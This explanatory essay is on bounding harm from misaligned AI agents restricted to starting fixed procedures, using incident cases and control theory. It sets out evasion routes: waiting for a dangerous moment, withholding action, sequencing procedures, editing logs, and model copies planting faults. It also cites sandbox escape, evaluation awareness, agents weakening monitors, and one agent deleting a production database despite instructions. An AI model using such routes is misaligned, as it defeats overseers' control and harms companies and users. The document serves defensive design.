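In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) reconstructed the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks. At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill by phoning the three warning officers on duty and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the agency's procedures, also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

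The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard only that sentence and believed the threat was real. At 8:07, the officer opened a menu that listed both live and test alerts and chose the live missile alert. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes". The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so investigators couldn't rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and picked the live alert by accident.

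The officer could choose only from a menu of prewritten messages, but the fixed wording did nothing to prevent the harm. It may have contributed, because Wiley found that ready-made templates made it easy to click through without paying attention to the text. Nobody could stop the message after the officer sent it. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) reports that the mobile networks passed it on within seconds and had no discretion to question it. McGinnis told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because the others on duty had understood that it was a drill.

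A delay can also turn an approved action into a harmful one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes a failure in the system that directs customers to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Computers find the service through DNS, the internet's directory of names and their numerical addresses. A program called the Planner writes plans that set which addresses the directory should list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans but don't decide what they contain. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

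Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through its plan, the Planner wrote many newer ones, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The first Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its own much older one. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but this was no longer true. Meanwhile, the second Enactor had begun deleting very old plans, and it deleted the one the first Enactor had just applied.

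The directory then listed no addresses for the service. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours, and other Amazon services had problems for much longer.

AWS mentions no mistake in any of the plans. The damage came from applying an old plan late and then deleting it, and nobody intended either. An agent with bad goals could deliberately do what the slow Enactor did by accident. If it can hold back approved plans and release any of them later, it can choose among all the plans it has kept, even though its official job is only to apply the latest one.

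### How often to start

A single start may do so little harm that a reviewer reasonably ignores it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to recognise when it had filled customers' orders, so it kept sending more. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The trades covered 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

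Knight's loss works out to roughly $115 per order. Its program was defective, but an agent that could only press a reviewed "buy 100 shares" button could do similar damage if nothing limited how fast it pressed.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of starts. During the DynamoDB failure, another Amazon program lost its leases on many of the physical servers it manages. A lease is a temporary record that the program manages a server, and without one the server can't host new virtual machines. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew all the leases at once, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them. It queued more attempts, which added to the backlog, and it stopped making progress.

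AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The program was supposed to make each of these attempts to renew a lease, and a few hundred would probably have caused no trouble. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, which cleared the queues. The program had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

### In what state of the world

The effect of a fixed procedure can depend heavily on the state, as the rollback button shows. Suppose version 42 of the company's web service lets strangers read customers' orders, and the engineers release version 43 to fix this. Until version 44 comes out, pressing the button restores version 42 and exposes the orders again. After that, the button restores version 43, which includes the fix, so it is safe to press again.

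If the company releases four urgent fixes a year and each remains the latest version for two days, pressing the button would remove an urgent fix on 8 days out of 365. A confused agent that presses it on a random day therefore has about a 2% chance of removing one. An agent that wants to remove one can read the release notes and wait for an urgent fix, so its chance of success is close to 100%, even if it presses the button only once a year.

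Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A reviewer who tried the button on 50 randomly chosen days would still have about a one-in-three chance of missing every dangerous day. Even on a dangerous day, the test might appear to succeed, because version 42 would start normally and serve its pages. The reviewer would have to check specifically for the missing fix to notice the problem.

A rollback can also fail when both versions work well on their own. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* warns that the software may still break during or after the change from one to the other. For example, version 43 might save customers' addresses in a format that version 42 can't read. *You can't have a rollback button* goes further and argues that no such button is safe on a running system, because a web application has no versions, only a current state that includes its databases and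 everything else it interacts with.

This is too strong as practical advice, since many releases change only the wording of a page, and undoing them is harmless. But it is right that the rollback button restores only the old code and leaves everything else as it is now. Whether pressing it is safe therefore depends on what else has changed since the old code last ran.

An agent may be able to create a dangerous state instead of waiting for one. Suppose the rollback script restores the newest earlier version marked "healthy", and the agent's duties include marking versions as healthy or faulty. The agent can then choose any of the ten old versions by marking the more recent ones as faulty before pressing the button. This gives the agent parameter authority again, even though the button still takes no arguments.

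An agent that can edit the instructions a procedure follows regains authoring authority. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for a software patch, downloads one, saves it to a file and runs the file. Engineers could replace the last tool with a button that always runs the same file. Whoever could write to that file would still decide what the button did, even though the setup would look like invocation-only authority. *ChainFuzzer* also lists databases, search indexes and caches as places where one tool can leave something for another to use. A reviewer therefore has to find out everything a procedure reads and who can change it.

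Some influence over what a procedure reads may be unavoidable, but engineers can make it very narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and can answer only whether it contains an invoice. Hidden instructions in a file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but they can't affect what happens to the other files. An attacker who controls three files has three yes-or-no choices, instead of control over everything the assistant reads and sends.

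### Whether to start at all

The Hawaii alert also shows the harm that can result when nobody starts the right procedure. The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. At 8:12, the agency cancelled further transmission, but the message stayed on people's phones, with no notice that they were safe.

The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready to send. According to Wiley, staff first phoned local agencies and broadcasters and posted on social media. They then discussed which category of message to use, consulted the federal emergency agency and wrote a correction. It went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

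The staff wanted to send a correction but didn't have the button, whereas an agent with bad goals could have the button and choose not to press it. Taking permissions away can't prevent this, because the agent can always do nothing. In the earlier notation, the worst harm *W*(*A*, *s*) can never be lower than *L*(*p*₀(*s*)), the harm that follows when the agent does nothing. For a missile-warning system, doing nothing includes giving no warning during a real attack.

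Giving an agent a job can make its inaction more harmful. Before the company in the rollback example had an agent, an alarm might have woken an engineer within ten minutes. The company might switch off that alarm because the agent is watching. If a fault then occurs at two in the morning and the agent doesn't start a rollback, the agent will have caused an outage that could last six hours, until people arrive at eight.

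Inaction is also harder to notice, because pressing the button leaves a log entry while not pressing it may leave no record. The agent could respond properly to 19 faults and ignore a twentieth that exposes data it wants to leak. Deciding when a rollback is due usually takes judgment, so the agent's overseers may be unable to tell whether it ignored the fault deliberately.

### In what order

An agent that can pause releases and roll them back can disable the rollback procedure by pausing releases. The order in which an agent runs procedures can also cause harm that a reviewer would miss by testing each procedure separately, however thoroughly.

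Suppose a company has two queues of jobs and two reviewed procedures for retrying them:

- Procedure A deletes everything in the second queue, then moves the jobs from the first queue into it, making two copies of each.
- Procedure B does the same in the other direction.

If a reviewer runs A repeatedly, the first run empties the first queue and the second run empties the other. Two runs of B also leave both queues empty, so each procedure seems safe however often it runs by itself. But if an agent alternates between them, the number of jobs doubles with every run. One job in the first queue becomes two jobs after A, four after B, eight after another A, and 1,048,576 after 20 runs.

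Control engineers have studied this problem for decades. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain that switching between systems that are each stable on their own can make the whole unstable, but that the whole remains stable if the switching is slow enough. In the queue example, running each procedure twice before changing to the other is slow enough.

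### Counting the choices

These choices multiply when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose an agent has one button and can press it at most once a day, on any hour. It can choose one of 24 times or not press the button at all, which makes 25 possible histories for the day, or about 4.6 bits of choice. If it can press the button every hour, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision each hour, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible histories, or 24 bits of choice.

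A menu adds choices even faster. If an agent can start one of ten procedures, or none, at each of six steps, it has 11⁶ = 1,771,561 possible sequences, or about 20.8 bits. That is more than the 1,048,576 values of a 20-bit parameter, which could select one customer out of a million.

A telephone keypad works in a similar way. It has ten digit buttons, none of which takes a parameter, but six presses can enter any of a million numbers because the phone remembers the earlier digits. Engineers could build the equivalent of a keypad by accident. Suppose a tool for managing customer records has three buttons. The first keeps the top half of the current list, the second keeps the bottom half, and the third deletes the record on the list if only one is left. With 20 presses of the first two buttons, an agent can reduce a list of 1,048,576 customers to any one of them, then delete that customer's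 record with the third. A reviewer might miss this and consider the third button a cautious design.

How much of this choice matters depends on what the system retains from each step. The table gives the maximum number of different results for ten procedures and six steps.

| What affects the result | Different results, at most | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which procedures run, their order, how often each runs, and at which steps | 1,771,561 | 20.8 |
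| Which procedures run, their order and how often each runs | 1,111,111 | 20.1 |
| Which procedures run and how often each runs | 8,008 | 13.0 |
| Only which procedures run | 848 | 9.7 |

Ignoring the idle steps makes little difference, but making the order irrelevant removes more than 99% of the possibilities. Procedures that give the same result in any order, such as sending separate fixed alerts to different teams, are therefore much easier to review as a group. Using procedures that have the same effect however often they run, such as setting a website to read-only mode, reduces the number further. One of the 848 remaining results could still be a disaster, so whether they are acceptable has to be judged separately.

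### How harmless procedures combine

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that organises a user's files. Its plan-then-execute design limits it to two commands, one that searches for files and one that moves them. Text hidden in a file could still make the assistant use these seemingly harmless commands to find confidential documents and copy them to a public network drive.

In this example, the assistant chooses what to search for and where to put the results, so it has parameter authority. Fixing both choices in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one button gathers every document about the current project into a private folder, where the user can look through them, and another publishes whatever is in that folder. Someone reviewing the first button sees files moving between private places, and someone reviewing the second sees a tool for publishing files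 that a person has selected. An agent that presses the first button and then the second publishes the project's confidential documents.

The second procedure runs in the state the first one leaves behind. If *p* runs in state *s* and *q* runs next, the result is *q*(*p*(*s*)), and the reviewer of *q* may never have considered *p*(*s*). Here, the reviewer of *q* assumed that a person had chosen the folder's contents.

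Clark and Wilson's method can deal with this if someone states the assumption. Suppose the company's definition of a valid state includes "the outgoing folder contains nothing confidential". The gathering procedure then fails its review, because it can turn a valid state into an invalid one. If every procedure passes, no sequence of them can put a confidential document in the folder. But someone has to think of this condition, and neither procedure seems to need it when reviewed separately.

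*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the problem. It takes everything an agent can do, adds whatever those abilities make possible together, and repeats until there is nothing more to add. Spera calls the result the closure, and a set of abilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. For example, gathering and publishing are each safe alone, but together they make a leak possible.

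Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that the counterexample is deliberately minimal. The closure is more useful for checking, because a computer can calculate it quickly even for a large set of tools. But the calculation includes only combinations that someone has written down as rules, so it would miss the leak if nobody had recorded that gathering and publishing together can cause one.

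Checking every pair of procedures isn't enough either. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its customer database and has a separate, reviewed procedure for erasing each one before maintenance. Running any two leaves one copy intact, but running all three destroys the data. With ten procedures, there are 45 pairs to check, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, even before considering the order in which they run.

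Flaws that involve several tools seem to be common in existing AI agents. *ChainFuzzer* tested 20 open-source applications with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 (83%) required more than one tool. The method was designed to find multi-tool flaws, so their true share may be lower. The tools also took arguments, so an agent that could only start fixed actions would probably have fewer of these flaws.

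One response is to approve tools as a set. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give each tool a policy that includes how sensitive its data may be and whether it can send data outside the company. Before a session starts, their system combines the policies of all the agent's tools and always keeps the strictest rule, so adding a tool never loosens the combined policy. It refuses a set that includes both a tool for confidential files and one that sends data to the internet.

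This prevents many leaks but rules out a lot of useful work. With 16 sample policies, the default setting blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser setting, which lets a tool handle data above its usual level of sensitivity, still blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. The rules mainly concern how data moves, so they wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from erasing all three copies of a database.

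No method can settle the question for every possible set of procedures. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems in which users run fixed commands, in any order, to grant or remove access rights. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether someone could eventually obtain a right they should not have. These commands take parameters, so the result might not hold for commands without them.

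An agent that can only choose which of two procedures to start, with no parameters to set, can still raise a question that no general method can answer, at least when the procedures work on numbers without a fixed upper limit. Procedures A and B each replace the lengths of the two queues with fixed multiples of the old lengths. Such a step can be written as a matrix, a table of numbers showing how much each old value contributes to each new one. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of matrices with rational entries, whether applying them in some order produces exponential growth. *Undecidable problems associated with variational quantum algorithms* (2025) adds that the related question of whether the results always stay within some limit is undecidable even for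 two matrices.

These results don't prevent a reviewer from proving that a particular set of procedures is safe. Harrison and colleagues make this point about their own theorem and give an algorithm for checking safety in systems where each command makes only one change. If a system has a small number of possible states, a program can also try every sequence until it finds no new states.

Another approach is to find a quantity that none of the procedures can increase. If A and B moved each job without copying it, neither could increase the total number of jobs, so no sequence of them could either. Shorten and colleagues review a similar technique for control systems, which involves finding a single measure that decreases no matter which system is running. A company can often change its procedures to make such a proof possible. Changing A and B so that they don't duplicate jobs would take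 one line of code each, and the reviewer would no longer need to consider the order in which an agent might run them.

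## When permission only to start things limits a misaligned agent

A company may be able to calculate the most harm a misaligned agent could do by starting a procedure or failing to start it, even though the company can't see the agent's goals. The calculation needs five premises about one agent with one procedure over a set period, such as a night.

1. The agent can affect the world only by starting the procedure.
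2. The agent can't change the procedure or anything the procedure reads, except through the runs it starts.
3. One run adds at most *h* of harm, in any state in which the agent can start it.
4. The agent can start at most *k* runs in the period, and their harms add, so a run does no extra damage because others came before it.
5. If the agent never starts the procedure, the resulting harm is at most *w*.

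If all five hold, the total harm is at most *kh* + *w*. The proof takes two lines:

- If the agent starts nothing, the harm is at most *w*.
- Each run adds at most *h*, and the agent can start at most *k* of them, so the total is at most *w* + *kh*.

The count is complete because the agent can't alter the procedure and has no other way to cause effects. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals or intelligence.

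Suppose the company in the rollback example puts its agent on duty from midnight to eight. The tool blocks any rollback that would remove a security fix, so an unnecessary rollback costs at most $2,000 in lost sales. The software allows three rollbacks a night. A fault that starts at midnight and lasts until the staff arrive at eight costs $1,500 an hour, or $12,000. The agent can do at most 3 × $2,000 + $12,000 = $18,000 of harm in a night.

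| Arrangement | *k* | *h* | *w* | Most harm in a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| One rollback a night | 1 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| An alarm wakes an engineer, who fixes any fault within 30 minutes | 3 | $2,000 | $750 | $6,750 |
| The tool can remove a security fix, at a cost of up to $500,000 | 3 | $500,000 | $12,000 | $1,512,000 |

The alarm helps more than the stricter limit on rollbacks because most of the possible harm in the original arrangement comes from the agent doing nothing. These figures help the company decide how large a possible loss to accept, but they don't predict its actual losses, because the agent would do no harm on most nights.

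The limit also grows with the length of the period. Over 365 nights, $18,000 a night comes to about $6.6 million. If the staff would notice a bad night and take the button away the next morning, the company risks only one night's loss. But a careful agent might cause harm that looks like ordinary bad luck, and at $500 a night this adds up to $182,500 a year.

The same formula works for a menu, or for a tool with parameters, if *h* covers the worst procedure or the worst permitted value after any sequence of earlier runs.

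### Routes that nobody listed

People can easily misjudge what an agent can reach. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging (testing) environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on Railway's interface, including deleting volumes. Crane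 says PocketOS didn't know this.

The deletion took a single request, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted them too, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. The next day, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

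The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a wrong guess would account for everything that happened, and there is no sign of bad goals.

PocketOS had not limited the agent to starting reviewed procedures, since the agent could write and run its own commands. But the incident shows how a list of an agent's powers can be wrong. An engineer listing this agent's powers the day before would probably have written "can change web domains" next to that token, or left the token out because it belonged to other work. A useful audit has to cover every file the agent can read and establish what each credential can actually do. It is simpler to give the agent no shell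 and no credentials, and have a separate program hold the credentials and run the procedure.

Anthropic has measured how often its models use such a route when one exists. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

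That is a large improvement, but the proof requires that the agent have no other route. If an agent used 3.1% of the gaps it met, it would have about a 79% chance of using at least one of 50. Ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than these tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. A model that reaches outside in a third of cases would still do so in more than one case in 100 after a 96% reduction.

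Test results are even weaker evidence about an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from the company's automated behavioural audits, another model judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A company therefore has to close the gaps, and shouldn't rely on a low escape rate to show that its agent has no other route.

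A misaligned agent can also influence people through text they read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a sufficiently skilled Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, could trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control, even if its confinement were otherwise perfect. The rollback agent has a little of this power if its tool call includes a field for its reasons, because an engineer who reads them in the log may act on them. The company could remove the field or have the agent choose from a short list of reasons.

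### Changing what the procedure reads

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them. An agent that can do this can probably also change the limits on a procedure, unless it has no access to those limits.

Those limits depend on data that a reviewer might not consider part of the procedure. If the rollback tool counts the night's rollbacks by reading a log, an agent that can delete log entries can start rollbacks as often as it likes. If the tool checks a list of security fixes before it runs, anyone who can edit the list can decide which fixes the tool protects. The agent must therefore be unable to change the log, the list or the script.

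A rollback changes one thing that the next rollback reads, because the faulty release becomes the "previous version". The premise allows this, but *h* must then include the harm if a second press restores the faulty release.

Restricting the agent on night duty isn't enough if other copies of the same model write the releases. A misaligned model could put a hidden fault in version 42 and remove it in version 43. On the first night version 43 was live, the copy with the rollback button could bring the fault back. Neither copy would have changed the rollback script, and the tool's check for security fixes would find nothing if the model had described version 43 as a routine update. The company has to treat all the copies as one agent, as it must for writing and reviewing a procedure.

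### The worst moment to start

An agent that waits for a bad moment does harm more often than random tests suggest. Suppose a rollback would do serious harm in 0.1% of hours, or about nine hours a year. If an agent started a rollback once a day at a random hour, one rollback in 1,000 would do serious harm.

An agent that can recognise a dangerous hour can wait for it. If 0.1% of hours are dangerous, there are about nine a year. If no two fall on the same day, 24 × 0.1% = 2.4% of days contain one, so an agent that acts once a day and picks the worst hour does serious harm 24 times as often as one that picks an hour at random. If dangerous hours occur independently, some fall on the same day and the figure drops slightly, to 2.37%. If all nine come in a row, they affect only one or two days a year, but an agent that wants to do serious harm only once can wait for one of those days.

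Testing alone can't rule this out. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of hours are dangerous, a reviewer needs about 3,000 random tests without a failure. To be equally confident that an agent with a year to choose from has less than a 1% chance of finding a dangerous hour, the reviewer has to show that the share of dangerous hours is below 1% divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. That takes about 2.6 million tests without a failure, or five years of testing at one a minute.

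A check inside the procedure takes much less work. If the rollback tool compares the two versions and stops whenever the older one lacks a security fix, the agent gains nothing by waiting for an urgent fix. This is why the premise about *h* covers only states in which the agent can start the procedure. The reviewer still has to think of each danger and write a check for it, but doesn't have to estimate how often the danger arises.

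### Limited choice in theory

Two theoretical proposals for making an AI system safe also limit its choices. One limits how far the system can depart from ordinary behaviour, and the other limits what it can say.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the first, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may find a strange and harmful way to achieve its goal, such as crashing the stock market to make money. A quantilizer instead starts from a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top part of the ranking, which is the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer.

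Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property that makes this safer. If *D*(*a*) is the probability that a person would take action *a*, and *q* is the fraction of the ranking that the quantilizer picks from, then the probability *Q*(*a*) that the quantilizer takes it satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/*q* times the person's. This limit is 10 times the person's average harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

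The factor of 24 for the worst hour of the day comes from the same calculation. If a random start is equally likely to fall in any of 24 hours, each hour has a probability of 1/24. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/24 always picks the top-ranked hour, so by the formula it can do at most 24 times the average harm. Each additional bit of choice doubles this limit. For an agent that can choose any hour in a year, the factor is 8,760, so a button that does $20 of harm on average could do up to $175,200 in its worst hour.

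Taylor's guarantee applies to an agent built to choose at random, and a misaligned agent may not choose that way. However, ordinary software can add the randomness from outside the agent. If the agent chooses only the day for a maintenance job and the software picks the hour at random, the factor falls from 8,760 (the hours in a year) to 365. This wouldn't work for a rollback that has to happen immediately.

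Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an Oracle has unlimited intelligence and wants to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people know or strongly suspect are safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. To allow more general answers, its designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

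A menu of reviewed procedures limits the agent in the same way, since the agent's intelligence doesn't matter if every item is harmless whenever the agent starts it. This is usually harder to be sure of for a procedure than for an answer, because a rollback changes the servers immediately, whatever state they are in, while the word "yes" does nothing until a person acts on it.

### When runs combine

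Limiting the harm of one run may not limit the harm of several. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person has a one-in-ten chance of taking each. The person would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer whose goal ranks the harmful step first every time would take all ten with certainty, even though each choice stays within the tenfold limit.

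*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate what the agent should do. But it assumes that the costs are independent, which raises much the same problem as assuming that harms add.

Oracles have this problem too. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

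Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each answer, rewarding the Oracle for it and ending the episode before asking the next question. They also require the Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing from a plan that takes several answers. Overseers can't assume this about a misaligned agent, which may behave well now to get something it wants later.

A company can instead lock the button after each rollback until an engineer has checked the servers and reset it. Then *k* is 1 between resets, so the company needs to know much less about how several runs might combine. But the engineer has to look for lasting changes and undo them before resetting the button, because otherwise the agent could continue a sequence.

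Harms can also add up across companies. If 1,000 companies use the same misaligned model and each accepts a limit of $18,000 a night, the copies could do $18 million of harm in one night, or more if the failures made each other worse. Only a regulator or the model's developer is likely to be able to consider the total.

### The cost of silence

Any agent can choose to do nothing, so the company can reduce *w* only by giving someone or something else a way to act. If the company keeps its old alarm and engineers still respond to it, an agent that never presses the button leaves the company no worse off than it was without one. The only new harm the agent can do is then *kh*, which is $6,000 a night in the rollback example. If the company switches the alarm off, an agent that never presses the button can also cost it the full $12,000.

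The old protection may be hard to keep. If the agent handles every fault for a year, the engineers get no practice in responding to the alarm, and someone may suggest removing the alarm to save money. The company could run a monthly drill, turning the agent off for a night to check that the alarm still works and that people still wake up. It could then base *w* on how long they took to respond.

### Five cases

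The premises are easier to meet for some actions than for others.

| Case | Worst result of one start | Possible limit on repeated starts | Worst result of never starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A train stops where passengers can't get out | A person has to restart the train | An accident that a stop would have prevented |
| Rollback | An urgent security fix disappears | The button locks after each use | A faulty release stays live until morning |
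| Public alert | People are hurt while fleeing a threat that doesn't exist | An official has to reset the system | Nobody gets a warning of a real attack |
| Fixed payment to a fixed payee | The customer pays money that they don't owe | One payment a month | The customer pays a late fee |
| Monitor that can only pause a job | The job stops halfway through a change | Two pauses a day | The job does all the harm it can |

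An agent can suitably be given an emergency stop button if the button is added to the existing safeguards. A railway that keeps its drivers, signals and passenger handles loses nothing if the agent never stops a train. However, even one stop can be dangerous, for instance if a train is on fire in a tunnel. The railway could have the train continue to the next station before braking, so that the agent can't choose to stop it in the tunnel.

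The rollback needs more preparation. The company has to add the check for security fixes, lock the button after each use and keep the alarm. It also has to find out whether the old version can still read the current data. This is all ordinary engineering that the company can do once and use every night.

For a public alert, all five premises could hold and the limit would still be unacceptable. One false missile warning can injure people, and Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct the one it sent in 2018. Far more people could die if the agent failed to warn them of a real attack. The harms don't simply add up, because people who have received three false alerts may ignore a fourth that is real. An agency could make the button work only when a separate set of sensors has detected a missile, or let the agent propose an alert that an officer then sends. Both make a false alert less likely, but they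 could also block or delay a true one, so the agency needs another way to send it.

The payment example allows the most exact calculation. Suppose an agent can pay Ana's monthly rent of $100 to Ben at most once a month, and the late fee is $25. The formula gives a limit of $125 a month, which is slightly too high because the agent can't both make the payment and miss it. Ana can directly lose at most $100, if the agent pays after she has moved out. The loss could be larger if the payment took her last $100 on the day she needed it for medicine, so the procedure should also leave a minimum balance in her account. The payee is fixed only if the agent can't edit the record that holds Ben's account number.

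The monitor is an AI agent that watches a job run by another agent and can only pause it. Suppose the job moves a company's customer records to a new database. A pause costs $500 an hour, a person looks into it within two hours, and the monitor can pause the job twice a day. Its pauses can then cost at most $2,000 a day, provided the job can stop only between complete steps, so that a pause never leaves half a record in each database. But if the job could destroy $5 million worth of data, the monitor's failure to pause it could cost $5 million.

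Limiting the monitor to a pause button therefore addresses only a tiny part of the risk. The company has to limit the job itself, for example by keeping the old database until someone has checked the new one. Removing that protection because a monitor is watching would also be a mistake, especially if the monitor and the agent doing the job are copies of the same model.

The company would also find it hard to tell whether a pause was justified, because it never sees what the paused job would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar difficulty with an Oracle that recommends research projects, and suggest also funding a random project for comparison. The company could let some paused jobs finish on a copy of the data, along with a few the monitor had allowed, and compare the damage. A monitor that often paused harmless jobs or let harmful ones through would stand out, unless it could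 tell which jobs the company was going to check.

### Is the limit worth its cost?

People who favour strict limits argue that nothing else provides a guarantee. Crane concludes from the PocketOS deletion that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is only advice to the model. In Crane's view, the access tokens and the software that carries out destructive operations have to enforce the rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the Oracle because nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and a method that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones.

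The objection is that these limits remove most of an agent's usefulness. In tests of tool-using agents, one model failed to finish more than half of ordinary tasks under the strictest defence. Each such failure gives engineers a reason to add another procedure. If the agent needs to restore any of ten versions in any of five regions, they could write 50 separate procedures, but these would give the agent the same choices as one tool with two parameters.

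Long lists are also hard to review. With 200 procedures, an agent that can start one or none at each of six steps has about 66 trillion possible sequences, so reviewers have to rely on a general proof or trust the agent's judgment about which procedures to use. Trusting that judgment gives the agent back the discretion that the company meant to remove.

This objection is right about the number of choices, but a long list of buttons still excludes every action that isn't on it. An agent with 50 rollback buttons can't delete the customer database, whereas the agent at PocketOS could delete one even though nobody had considered allowing it. Engineers can also shorten the list by removing buttons the agent hasn't needed for a year and by choosing procedures that don't affect each other.

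Limits can make an agent more useful if its goal is slightly wrong. Carey compared agents that maximised a score, quantilizers, and agents that imitated human players in three simulated games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers did badly by the designer's real measure in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. These were small experiments with simple games, so they don't show how much a company would gain or lose by limiting a modern agent.

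Much of the disagreement is about probability. Suppose an agent that can write its own fixes saves the company $100,000 a year more than one that can only press a rollback button, and the worst thing it could do would cost $10 million. The extra freedom is worth it on average only if the chance of that disaster is below about 1% a year. Someone who considers misalignment very unlikely will accept that the chance is that low, but someone who doubts that tests can detect misalignment has no good basis for such a low figure. If good backups reduce the worst loss to $200,000, the freer agent is worth having unless the chance of disaster is above 50% a year, so the two sides have much less to disagree about.

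More capable agents will strengthen both arguments. They will save more money when free to write their own fixes, and, as O’Rahilly and Kaviani warn, they will get better at escaping a sandbox. A company that replaces its rollback agent with a newer model can keep its old figures for *h*, *k* and *w* if the procedure and the other protections haven't changed. But it has to check again that the agent has no other route and can't change what the procedure reads, because the new model may find a gap the old one missed.
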